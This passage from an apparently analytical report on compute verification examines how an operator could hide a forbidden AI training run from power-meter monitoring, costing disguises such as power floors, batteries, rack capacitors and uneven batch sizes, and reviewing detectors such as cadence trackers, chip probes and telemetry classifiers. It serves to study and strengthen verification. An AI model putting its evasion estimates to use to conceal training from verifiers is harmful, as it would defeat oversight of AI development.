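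It isn't clear whether the maximum floor has changed. The manual describes it as a value to read from each chip and gives no figures for particular models. But the limit matters less on newer racks, because their capacitors smooth the power again between the chips and the meter.

### What ramp limits cost

A cheater also has to hide the moments when the whole job stops. If one chip fails in ordinary synchronous training, all the others stop too, and the cluster's power draw collapses within seconds. Inference doesn't normally cause such drops, because each group of servers can keep running when another fails. Utilities also have reason to object to sudden jumps in demand. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to an increase.

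A ramp limit spreads the change over time. Suppose that power rises steadily from zero to full over *T* minutes and that throughput rises with it. The cluster then does half as much work during the ramp as it would at full power, so each start costs *T*/2 minutes. With *n* restarts a day, the share of throughput lost is

*r* = *n* × (*T*/2) / 1,440.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known count of interruptions. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, the largest model's run stopped 466 times, or 8.6 times a day. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for instance for software updates, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused most of the rest. With 10-minute ramps, the loss would have been 8.6 × 5 = 43 minutes a day, or 3%.

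Newer runs use more chips and therefore fail more often. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day at eight GPUs per server. For 100,000 GPUs they estimate a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, which is almost three times the rate per GPU. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, which are Blackwell chips like those in the reference run.

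The table scales each count to the 83,000 chips of the reference run, assuming that interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips.

| Basis | Restarts a day on 83,000 chips | Loss with 10-minute ramps | Loss with 1-minute ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 24 | 8% | 0.8% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 44 | 15% | 1.5% |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 51 | 18% | 1.8% |
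| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 66 | 23% | 2.3% |

The B200 figure is the least certain, since it comes from multiplying a count of only 17 failures by 165. But even the lowest estimate is well above the 3% for Llama 3. At the highest failure rate, a cluster with a 10-minute ramp would never reach full power. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves only eight minutes of training before the next failure.

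The formula somewhat overstates the loss because throughput doesn't fall in proportion to power. In Meta's projections, a GB200 at 75% of its rated power delivers 88% of its full performance, so chips in the upper part of a ramp run at nearly full speed.

Ramping down uses energy but no training time, because the job has already stopped. A linear 10-minute ramp from 80 MW to zero uses 6.7 MWh. With 24 interruptions a day, that adds up to 16 GWh over the reference run.

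A cheater can avoid most of the lost time by not ramping at all. If the ramp-down delay is longer than the recovery, the chips keep drawing power at the floor until training resumes, and the meter shows no interruption. Holding 80 MW for 10 minutes takes 13.3 MWh, twice as much as ramping down, but the cluster can then restart at full power, which saves five minutes of work on 83,000 chips. The extra energy comes to about one kilowatt-hour per chip-hour saved, which costs far less than an hour on such a chip is worth.

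With 24 interruptions a day, holding the power through every 10-minute recovery would take 32 GWh over the 100 days, more than the 20 GWh needed to fill every shallow dip completely.

Faster recovery would reduce this energy, and honest operators are already working on it. Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into replicas, each a group of thousands of chips that together hold a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its replica restarts while the others continue training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. With three-minute stalls and 24 interruptions a day, holding the whole cluster's power steady would take about 10 GWh, plus the energy the failed replica uses while it restarts.

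## Energy storage: what prototypes and installed systems cost

A power floor fills the dips by turning electricity into heat, but a battery or capacitor can store that electricity for the next peak. The chips still get full power whenever they compute, so training doesn't slow down.

Storage also lowers peak demand. With the shallow dip, the chips in the reference run would draw a steady 71.6 MW from the supply instead of peaking at 80 MW. An operator short of power could use the 8.4 MW difference to run more chips, which NVIDIA advertises as a benefit to its customers.

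### Little energy but a lot of power

To flatten the shallow dip, the storage has to absorb the difference between the mean and the dip, 71.6 − 56 = 15.6 MW, for 0.35 seconds. That is 5.5 megajoules, or 1.5 kWh, about what an electric oven uses in an hour. It then returns the same energy at 8.4 MW over the remaining 0.65 seconds.

| Storage for the reference run | Shallow dip | Deep dip |
|---|---|---|
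| Power absorbed in the dip | 15.6 MW | 41.6 MW |
| Power returned in the peak | 8.4 MW | 22.4 MW |
| Energy moved per iteration | 1.5 kWh | 4.0 kWh |
| Energy per chip | 66 joules | 175 joules |

The battery capacity itself costs very little. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that packs for stationary storage cost an average of $89 per kWh in 2026, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. At that price, 4 kWh of battery costs about $360.

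But a 4 kWh battery can't absorb 42 MW. At that rate it would fill in a third of a second, while the battery in the best-documented prototype needs at least 25 minutes to discharge. With cells like those, the operator would need about 6.5 MWh of battery for the shallow dip and 17 MWh for the deep one, just to carry the current. The operator would also need power converters that can switch between charging and discharging every second.

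The price of smoothing fast swings therefore depends on how much power the converters and cells can handle. If each iteration lasted two seconds instead of one, the storage would have to hold twice as much energy, but the power rating and most of the price would stay the same.

### A 10 kW prototype from Stanford

*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the electronics of the Stanford prototype that *EasyRider* introduced. The main parts are a filter of coils and capacitors that removes the fastest fluctuations, a regulator that holds the rack's supply at 400 volts, and a two-way converter that moves power between the rack and a 7.4 kWh lithium iron phosphate battery.

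Sensors measure the current the rack draws, and an analog circuit makes the battery current change in the opposite direction. This step uses no software, so the system also responds to unplanned events. In a power trace scaled to a 40 MW cluster, a computing fault made the load fall at 194 MW per second. A cluster relying on filler work would have had to detect the fault before it could respond.

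The parts for the 10 kW prototype cost about $3,500, or $350 per kW. At that price, the parts needed to handle the reference run's power swing would cost about $5.5 million with the shallow dip and $14.6 million with the deep one. The battery makes up a large fraction of the prototype's cost, partly because the team deliberately oversized it. Jensen and colleagues expect mass production to lower the price.

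These totals assume that the operator pays only for the power that flows in and out of storage. In the Stanford design, however, the rack's entire supply passes through the regulator, so the equipment has to match the rack's full power. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the equipment would cost less than 1.25% of the price of a $3.7 million GB200 rack, or about $46,000. With 72 chips per rack, the reference run needs about 1,150 racks, which cost $4.3 billion. The parts to equip them all would cost up to $53 million.

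Installation adds to the cost, and the best available guide to how much is the price of much larger batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Behind the numbers* gives a 2024 global average of $165 per kWh for complete battery systems, excluding construction and grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the financial firm Lazard of $38 million to $80 million for a 100 MW battery that lasts two hours. They treat this as an installed price. It works out to $190 to $400 per kWh, or 15% to 140% more than the equipment alone.

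The comparison is rough because the two estimates may cover different regions and types of system. Applying it to the Stanford parts gives an installed price of $6 million to $13 million for the shallow dip and $17 million to $35 million for the deep one. Equipment that arrives already fitted in the rack should cost near the lower end of each range.

### How flat the prototype makes the load

Jensen and colleagues designed the prototype to meet a ramp limit of 10% of rated power per second. Measurements closely matched their simulation and stayed within the limit. But the limit is a grid requirement, whereas a cheater needs to know how much of the 1 Hz oscillation gets through.

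The design equations give an answer. At frequency *f*, the share of an oscillation that remains is at most

1 / √(1 + (2π*f* / *β*)²),

where *β* is the ramp limit as a share of rated power per second. With *β* = 0.1 and *f* = 1 Hz, about 1/63 remains. In the reference run, that would reduce the oscillation from 13.6 MW to about 220 kW with the shallow dip, and from 36.3 MW to about 580 kW with the deep one. Both are far below Southern Company's 10 MW limit, but still 17 and 44 times the 13 kW error of the idealised meter reading.

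A cheater could flatten the power profile further by lowering *β*, which in the prototype depends on one resistor and one capacitor. The battery would then follow the load for longer before the grid took over, so it would need more energy but no more power. To store the energy when the load stops completely, the battery needs a usable capacity of up to *P* / *β*, where *P* is the rated power. For 80 MW of chips, that is 0.2 MWh at the prototype's setting. Reducing the oscillation to 13 kW would take 3.7 MWh with the shallow dip and 9.9 MWh with the deep one. A battery with the prototype's proportions would hold 59 MWh, which is enough for either dip.

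Precision might limit how well batteries can flatten the power profile. To cancel 99.9% of an oscillation, the battery current has to match the change in the rack's current to within about 0.1%. Small sensor errors could prevent this, and the published tests check the ramp limit rather than cancellation at this level. If all the racks had similar sensor errors, the remaining oscillations would add up in phase, as the original swings do.

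### Capacitors that come with the rack

Operators of newer NVIDIA racks may not need to buy separate storage for fast power swings. In the GB300, capacitors fill about half the volume of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. Across 83,000 GPUs, that is 1.5 kWh, almost exactly what the shallow dip requires. NVIDIA also announced the new power supplies for GB200 racks, the type used in the reference run.

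But the margin is small. A capacitor's voltage falls as it discharges, so a power supply can't use all of its energy, and NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the 65 joules are the total or the usable part. The deep dip needs 175 joules per chip, so these capacitors would run out partway through. Vera Rubin, with six times as much storage, would have about 390 joules per GPU, enough for both dips if its chips drew the same power.

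Jensen and colleagues describe the GB300's capacitors as suitable for fluctuations of up to 60 milliseconds. This is consistent with the calculation here, because 65 joules can replace either about 1,080 W for 60 milliseconds, which is roughly a chip's whole power draw, or 186 W for 0.35 seconds, which is about what the shallow dip requires.

NVIDIA tested the new supplies in one GB200 rack while it was training a language model. The supplies reduced peak demand by 30% and, according to NVIDIA, largely eliminated the variations in input power. Perfect flattening would lower the peak by only 10.5% with the shallow dip and 28% with the deep one, so the test job must have had deep dips or brief spikes. The dips were probably short, since the capacitors could cover them. NVIDIA doesn't say how much oscillation remained, which a cheater would need to know.

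### One large battery for the whole site

An operator could instead install one large battery where the site connects to the grid. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews storage at every level of a data center. It assigns batteries of this size to tasks that last minutes or hours, and equipment in the rack to fluctuations that last milliseconds to seconds.

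Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, used a simulation to test whether a site battery could also smooth the fast swings. They paired a 300 MW battery with a training load that varied by 375 MW. With instant measurements of the load, the battery cancelled the fluctuations completely. With a realistic delay of about 10 milliseconds and a control method that compensates for it, the variation fell by 87.5%, to 47 MW. The earlier reductions cited in the paper were smaller, at 40% to 60% for one type of battery control and 70% in a manufacturer's installation.

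A simple calculation shows why the delay matters. If the battery copies the load perfectly but *τ* seconds late, the share of an oscillation at frequency *f* that remains is

2 × sin(π*fτ*).

At 1 Hz, a 10-millisecond delay leaves 6% of the oscillation and a 20-millisecond delay leaves 13%. Lyu and colleagues found similar values, 5% and 10%, for fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a response time of about 100 milliseconds for lithium-ion storage, which would leave 62% of a 1 Hz oscillation.

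In the reference run with the shallow dip, the 5% that remained in the simulation would be about 0.6 MW, around 50 times the error of the idealised meter reading. The delay would have to be less than 0.2 milliseconds to bring the remainder down to that error. A cheater might avoid this problem by programming the battery to anticipate the next dip, since iterations are fairly regular. The simulated battery also increased fluctuations between 30 and 60 Hz almost tenfold, although from a very low level.

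Another option is to use a battery for slow changes in power and supercapacitors for fast ones, as *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) both propose. Supercapacitors respond quickly but hold too little energy to cover long interruptions.

Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage to smooth fast power swings. The AC-to-DC converters are already there, and if one storage unit fails, the rest of the data center's load stays smooth. If a site battery fails, it could expose the swings of the whole load. A site battery also wouldn't hide the swings from a verifier who placed meters between it and the chips.

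### Losses and wear

Storage loses some of the energy that passes through it. In the reference run, 13 GWh passes through storage with the shallow dip and 35 GWh with the deep one. If the battery and its converters lose 10%, which is plausible, the energy overhead is 1.3 GWh (0.8%) or 3.5 GWh (2.5%), compared with the 20 or 54 GWh that a power floor would burn.

At the 10 cents per kWh that Jensen and colleagues use, storage would save about $1.9 million per run with the shallow dip and $5 million with the deep one. Either way, the savings would cover the cost of the parts after about three runs, so burning the power would be cheaper for a single 100-day run.

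The battery would also go through 8.6 million charge cycles in those 100 days, but each would be tiny. A battery with the prototype's proportions, sized for the shallow dip alone, would hold 11.5 MWh, and each dip would move about 0.013% of that. Together, the cycles would equal roughly 1,100 full cycles, and lithium batteries normally last for thousands of those. The percentage and the full-cycle total are the same for the deep dip, which needs a proportionally larger battery.

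Jensen and colleagues used an ageing model to estimate how long their battery would last before its capacity fell to 80%. The estimate was about 60 years with a power trace from H100s, and about 10 years with deeper and more frequent swings. The model predicts such long lives because shallow cycles near half charge cause little wear.

The reference run would wear a battery sized only for the swing faster than the more demanding trace would, because the average current would be almost four times as high relative to capacity. If lifetime falls in proportion, the battery would last about three years, and the run would use up roughly a tenth of its life. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the conditions in the model, and Jensen and colleagues call for more experiments on battery lifetime. But the battery would wear out within one run only if its actual lifetime were about a tenth of the estimate.

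A more immediate problem is that small errors and losses gradually fill or empty the battery, which would eventually stop it from smoothing the load. The prototype drifted to 62% charge within a few hours. A controller now checks the charge every five seconds and sends a small corrective current, which brought the battery back to 50% in about 20 minutes. Jensen and colleagues also suggest using a larger battery, adding supercapacitors or flywheels, or letting the passive filter smooth the load before it reaches the battery.

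### Hiding a ten-minute stop

Smoothing out starts, crashes and long pauses requires far more stored energy than smoothing out one shallow dip. Holding 80 MW through a 10-minute stop takes 13.3 MWh, almost 9,000 times as much. Even a 30-second pause to save a checkpoint could require 0.7 MWh.

The battery hides a stop by charging, so it needs enough free capacity when the stop begins. It can release the energy slowly after training resumes. With one 10-minute stop an hour, close to the lowest failure rate estimated for the reference run, the battery would charge at about 67 MW during the stop and discharge at about 13 MW for the other 50 minutes. The meter would show a steady 67 MW. For a planned start, the battery would instead supply the chips while the draw from the grid rises gradually. A 10-minute linear ramp to 80 MW would take 6.7 MWh from the battery and let the chips work at full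 speed from the beginning.

Standard grid batteries store much more energy than this task needs. An 80 MW battery that lasts two hours holds 160 MWh. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) gives a global average of $117 per kWh for complete systems in 2025, so this one would cost about $19 million. Kothari reports that the price of stationary packs then rose 23%, or about $17 per kWh, in 2026. If suppliers passed this on, the system would cost about $21 million. Adding 15% to 140% for installation brings the total to between $25 million and $52 million.

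The price of storage also depends on where the site is. In 2025, storage systems in China cost about a third as much as in the United States, according to a BloombergNEF analyst cited in a Chinese business press report (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). Storage could therefore cost well above the global average at a US site and well below it at a site in China.

Some AI companies already own much larger batteries. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, xAI chose Tesla's Megapacks to handle load swings at its Colossus data center in Memphis. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 of them. If each holds about 3.9 MWh, like Tesla's Megapack 2 XL, about 41 would be enough for the reference run. Martucci (2026) reports in *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%* that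 the largest data center operators went from expressing interest in storage on or near their sites to placing firm orders in 2026.

An operator might also use the backup batteries that most data centers already have. These typically run for about five minutes, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, so they can store roughly half the energy needed to hide a 10-minute stop. But backup batteries have to stay charged in case the grid fails, whereas hiding a stop requires an empty one. Lyu and colleagues also say they run too briefly to be suitable for smoothing ramps repeatedly. Fitting the Stanford design to every rack would provide enough capacity, because batteries with the prototype's proportions would hold more than 110 MWh in total. But the operator would have to change the controls, because the prototype spreads a sudden stop over only about 30 seconds.

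Battery wear would be modest. With 24 stops a day, a 160 MWh battery would complete the equivalent of two full cycles a day, or 200 over the run. Grid batteries in the more active regions of China complete about 350 cycles a year, according to 陆.

The battery is still a poor investment for one run. Keeping the chips at full power through every stop takes 32 GWh, which costs $3.2 million at 10 cents per kWh. A battery with 10% losses would save $2.9 million of that but cost at least $25 million to install. It would pay for itself after about nine runs at the lowest installed price and 18 at the highest. A cheater would need another reason to buy one, such as a site that is short of power or wanting to avoid the extra energy use.

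### Is storage expensive?

In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues ranked storage in the rack against filler software and the GB200's built-in power smoothing. A low rating is better for energy use, cost and dependence on the training job's developer.

| Criterion | Filler software | Chip settings | Rack storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Medium | High | High |
| Training performance | Medium | Medium | High |
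| Energy use | High | High | Low |
| Cost | Medium | Low | High |
| Ability to meet the tightest limits | High | Medium | High |
| Dependence on the developer | High | Medium | Low |
| Lifetime | High | Medium | High |

Storage gets the best rating, alone or tied, on everything except cost, which is rated "high". Choukse and colleagues attribute that rating mainly to the large capacity needed when a job starts or stops. They doubt that storage large enough to cover these events would pay off, because starts and stops are rare compared with ordinary iterations. They recommend using storage for the regular swings, and filler or chip settings for starts, stops and any moments when the storage runs out. The chips and the storage would then have to exchange information about how much charge is left.

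Later prices support this division of work. Even at the highest installed price, storage for the fast swings costs $35 million, less than 1% of the $4.3 billion that the racks cost, and NVIDIA now includes enough capacitors for roughly the shallow case. The cost of storage for regular swings is therefore no longer "high". For long stops, it is still high compared with burning power, which needs no new equipment and costs about $3 million per run. But a battery that covers the stops would add only 0.6% to 1.2% to the price of the racks, which a cheater with the money for the cluster could afford.

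## Experiments that disguise training from a power sensor

Filler, power caps and storage leave the training schedule unchanged. A cheater can also change the schedule so that power draw still swings, but at irregular intervals. This needs no extra equipment, and the chips can keep running at full speed.

In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart list differences between training and inference that a verifier might look for. One is a sudden change in power across many chips at once, for instance when a run starts or saves a checkpoint. They judge that an operator could probably fake this "with small performance penalties". The estimates for ramps and batteries support this judgement for starts and stops, since keeping the reference run's power steady through every ten-minute stop would cost about $3 million. But the judgement doesn't cover the power swing that repeats in every iteration, and they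 had no experiments to base it on, which four studies from 2026 now provide.

### A detector that follows a drifting rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a facility meter could detect a large training run. They had no measurements from a real data center, so they simulated the power draw with Ko and Zhu's model, the source of the shallow dip. One large training run got 90% of the peak power, and the rest went to several small training jobs and fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further. For comparison, they simulated the same data center with inference in place of the large run. The simulated meter took 20 readings a second for five minutes.

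The simplest detector checks for a peak at one fixed frequency, which works badly because the iteration cadence drifts. Each iteration ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole job by tens of percent, for seconds or hours. The peak then spreads over many frequencies. In the simulation, the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a stable cadence, but only 59% when the cadence drifted by about 0.1 Hz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz.

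Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a frequency as it moves:

1. The detector cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. It divides each value by the median for that frame and takes the logarithm. The result, *L*, measures how far a frequency stands out from the others at that moment.
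3. It looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that stands out most in total. Each step to a neighbouring frequency costs the path one point.

The score is the total for the best path, averaged over the frames:

V = (1/*N*) × max [ sum of *L* along the path − number of frequency steps ],

where *N* is the number of frames. There are 23^36 possible paths, but a standard shortcut called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

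A training run's cadence changes slowly, so a path can follow it and score well in almost every frame. Inference also produces peaks, but at unrelated frequencies, and a path loses too many points jumping between them. The verifier sets a threshold that only 1% of inference windows exceed. In the simulation this threshold was about 0.91, and an example of inference scored 0.73.

This cadence tracker detected every undisguised run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested. An idealised test, given the average frequency pattern of both kinds of work, detected all of them, so a better detector could gain only a few percentage points.

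The meter can be quite simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second and to 32% with one-second averages. The minimum of two readings assumes the meter has no filter against fast oscillations. With a sharp filter, the meter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second.

Partial smoothing also did little to hide training. When the simulated supply line removed half of the swing at frequencies near the cadence, detection fell by at most two percentage points, so Google's method, which reduced power fluctuations by nearly half, probably wouldn't protect a cheater. Removing 90% to 100% of the swing near the middle of the range lowered detection to between 45% and 63%.

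It is unclear how far these results carry over to a real data center. Ko and Zhu's model covers only training, so Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference, which they haven't checked against real power traces. They treat all the inference as one large, noisy system. Many independent servers would produce a steadier total, so the rhythms of small, permitted training jobs would stand out more. The verifier might have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which would cause it to miss more forbidden runs.

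Some permitted work also draws power in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a scientific program with a cycle similar to that of training, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three more elaborate classifiers labelled each load as training in at least 97% of traces. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a site but doesn't prove a violation. The tracker also can't measure how large a run is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the separate question of how much hidden computation is consistent with a power trace.

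### Seven disguises that mostly failed

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight classes of disguise on the large run. They assumed the cheater knows how the detector works and what its threshold is.

The tracker still detected every run under five of them: irregular iteration boundaries, a cadence near the edge of the searched range, gentler transitions between the two phases, filled dips, and a larger share of other jobs behind the same meter. It also detected at least 97% of runs when the operator deliberately made the cadence drift.

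Irregular pauses between iterations did slightly better. They hid up to 24% of the five-minute windows, but made each token take 159% longer, so the reference run would last 259 days instead of 100. A stronger version, with a 375% slowdown, hid only 12% of the windows.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these slowdowns on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip. Using one chip is reasonable for pauses, since an idle chip loses the same share of its time in a cluster. They didn't measure how much irregular boundaries, moving the cadence, gentler transitions or mixing in other jobs would slow training. They found only that these disguises failed.

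### Did the filled dips give the run away?

The result for filled dips seems to conflict with Meta's experience. Ardestani and colleagues report that filler completely removed the power pulses caused by training, but the tracker detected every run in the filled-dip simulation, which ranged from no filling to complete filling.

The way the simulation fills dips probably explains this. In Ko and Zhu's model, the power of the compute phase varies randomly from one iteration to the next, typically by about 5% of the peak, which would be 4 MW in the reference run. The simulated filler raises each dip to the level of the compute phase in the same iteration. Even when the dips are filled completely, power stays level for only one iteration and then jumps to a new random level.

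Random steps like these have no strong peak at the cadence, but more of their variation is at the low end of the tracker's range than in the middle, so a path that stays at the low end could score well without following any rhythm. The small training jobs in the background also still have unfilled dips, and their rhythms may become easier to see when the large run is quiet. Either effect could have triggered the detector.

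Meta's filler and NVIDIA's power floor hold waiting chips near a fixed power, so they wouldn't produce this staircase, and the two results are compatible. Neither result establishes whether a verifier could detect training behind a truly flat line. The simulation doesn't show that a tracker could, and Meta wasn't looking for the cadence.

Kimpson and colleagues tested filler only in this artificial form and didn't test full-size storage. That leaves a large gap in the evidence, because filler slows training by less than 3% and storage doesn't slow it at all, so a cheater would probably try these methods first.

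### Uneven iterations and the price in learning

Only one disguise, extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration, hid many windows from the tracker. Its first form hid 55% of windows with no measurable slowdown, while milder versions hid at most 5%. A second form, which keeps the average amount of work per iteration unchanged, hid 73%. A refined tracker, which adds up the evidence from all paths instead of using only the best one, raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the second.

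Against the fixed-frequency tests, varying the work hid 88% of windows, again with no slowdown. If a verifier had only those tests, disguising the rhythm could add as little overhead as Scher and Thiergart expected for starts and checkpoints. To evade the better detector, the cheater has to use extreme variation, which makes the model learn less from each token.

The reason is that each update of the model relies on a single iteration's batch of data. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction. A larger batch gives a more accurate one, but once the direction is roughly right, more data adds little. Kimpson and colleagues describe this with a formula that McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2018:

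h(*B*) = *B* / (*B* + *B*crit).

Here *B* is the batch size and h(*B*) is the progress from one update, as a fraction of the progress from an update with a perfectly accurate gradient. *B*crit is the critical batch size, at which h(*B*) is one half.

In the small training experiment that Kimpson and colleagues ran, the critical size was about 1.75 times the ordinary batch. Counted in ordinary batches, the progress from one update is

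- ordinary batch: 1 / (1 + 1.75) = 0.36
- batch eight times as large: 8 / (8 + 1.75) = 0.82

The large batch uses eight times as much data but makes only 2.3 times as much progress. Very small batches use data more efficiently, but they contain too little to make up the loss.

To find the training overhead for a whole schedule, compare the progress per token under the ordinary and the uneven schedule:

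training overhead = [h(*B*₀) / *B*₀] / [mean of h(*B*) / mean of *B*] − 1,

where *B*₀ is the ordinary batch size. Suppose that batches alternate between half and one and a half times the ordinary size. The average amount of data per update stays the same, but the average progress falls from 0.364 to 0.342, so the model needs 6% more tokens. Such mild variation costs little. The overhead grows quickly as the variation becomes extreme, which is also when it starts to hide the run.

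The formula predicts a training overhead of 163% for the first form of the disguise. This prediction depends on the critical batch size, which varies between models. The predicted overhead would be 184% if the critical batch size were one ordinary batch, and 53% if it were 16.

Kimpson and colleagues also measured the overhead directly. They trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of web text, using a single A100 and repeating each schedule three times. The uneven schedules used the same data in the same order and changed only the amount of data in each update. They then checked how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same final loss, a measure of prediction error.

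The first form had an overhead of 267%, give or take 33 percentage points, meaning that ordinary training needed about 109 million tokens to do as well as the disguised run did with 400 million. The second form had an overhead of 93%, give or take 6 points, and ordinary training needed about 207 million tokens to match it.

The training settings may have suited the ordinary schedule better, so Kimpson and colleagues retuned the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, separately for ordinary training and for the second form. The second form's overhead fell only to 81%. They didn't retune the first form.

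At an 81% overhead, the reference run would take 181 days instead of 100, though such a large slowdown may not hold for a frontier model. With the measured critical batch size, the formula predicts an overhead of only about 25% for the second form, less than a third of what the experiment found after retuning. The formula assumes the best possible learning rate (which sets the size of each parameter change) for every batch size, but the search covered only a few combinations of settings. A cheater with a skilled team might therefore get closer to the prediction. The formula may instead leave out some real damage from uneven updates, which would fit with the first form also doing worse than predicted.

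The difference matters because an overhead of 25% is close to the 20% that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could easily tolerate. Frontier models are also thousands of times larger than the one in the test, and the ratio of their critical batch size to the batch size they use may be quite different. Kimpson and colleagues consider it an open question whether the overhead holds at that scale. A verifier can take the result as evidence that this disguise currently adds a large overhead, but shouldn't rely on 81% as a minimum.

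### Watching for a whole day

A cheater also has to stay hidden for much longer than five minutes. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a verifier who acted on every alarm would falsely accuse an honest operator about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence from successive windows.

They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows. If *p* is roughly the share of inference windows that score at least as high, the window's evidence is

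e = 1 / (2√*p*).

The verifier multiplies these values as windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical inference window, with *p* = 0.5, has an evidence value of 0.7, so the product tends to shrink while the operator is honest. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 inference windows has a value of 35. Starting from 1, two such windows in a row bring the product to about 1,250 and trigger the alarm.

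If the windows are independent, an honest operator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering this alarm, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest facilities triggered it within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

| Uneven iterations | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Training overhead | 267% | 93% (81% after retuning) |
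| Runs still undetected after an hour | 32% | 56% |
| Runs still undetected after six hours | 0% | 25% |
| Runs still undetected after a day | 0% | 13% |

The test missed 26 of the 200 simulated runs (13%), and watching for longer would hardly have helped. For 25 of them, the evidence didn't grow on average, so the test might never have caught them.

The 13% also doesn't measure a careful cheater's chance of escaping detection. Whether a run escaped depended strongly on its cadence, which the simulation chose at random. A cheater who knows the detector could try to pick a favourable cadence, although the model, network and batch size limit the choice. But the simulated runs kept the same basic cadence and background all day and never crashed, whereas a real cheater would have to keep up the disguise for about six months, through dozens of restarts a day.

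### A probe on a single chip

A verifier could also measure closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data.

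At this speed, the probe can detect the stages within an iteration. The most recognisable is the update to the model's parameters, which does not happen during inference. The update depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so it draws less current than the computation around it.

The researchers then made 680 recordings of training, using four classes of disguise. They first tested a classifier trained only on ordinary work. They then gave it examples of three classes of disguise and tested it on the fourth, to measure how well it detected a disguise that the verifier hadn't anticipated. The table shows the results, with throughput losses for four of the models converted into slowdowns.

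| Class of disguise | Throughput lost | Slowdown | Detected without examples of disguises | Detected after learning the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-up parameter updates | 28–56% | 39–126% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 64–72% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing in inference | 48–56% | 93–128% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Small updates mixed into inference | 34–69% | 51–226% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

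Small updates were the hardest to detect because they change only a few of the model's parameters and occupy very little of the recording. An extra rule that looks for the brief drop in current during an update raised detection to 98–100%. The disguise is also of limited use for training a frontier model from scratch because it restricts which parameters can change.

All four disguises add far more than 20% overhead, but Gargiulo and Kulp don't claim that these are the disguises with the lowest overhead. None of the four is designed to smooth the power draw. A battery elsewhere in the rack wouldn't smooth the draw that this probe measures, because the probe sits between the battery and the chip.

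But the probe needs access to individual chips, and the reference run has 83,000 of them. Nobody has shown that the same details are visible when a meter records thousands of chips together, and the facility meter in the cadence study takes only 20 readings a second. The inference recordings also leave out a large part of what a commercial inference service does, because the models only processed prompts and didn't generate text.

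### Telemetry and a cheater who knows the detector

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own sensors to record nine measurements every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their data cover 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in total. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguise to get training past their classifier, retraining it on the new disguises each round.

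The final classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows in which the chip was doing something else. To imitate an unexpected disguise, the researchers left one family of disguises at a time out of the classifier's training data. Detection still stayed at 99.6% or higher for all the disguises spread across several chips. That is encouraging, because frontier training can't run on a single chip, but the largest test used only one server with eight chips.

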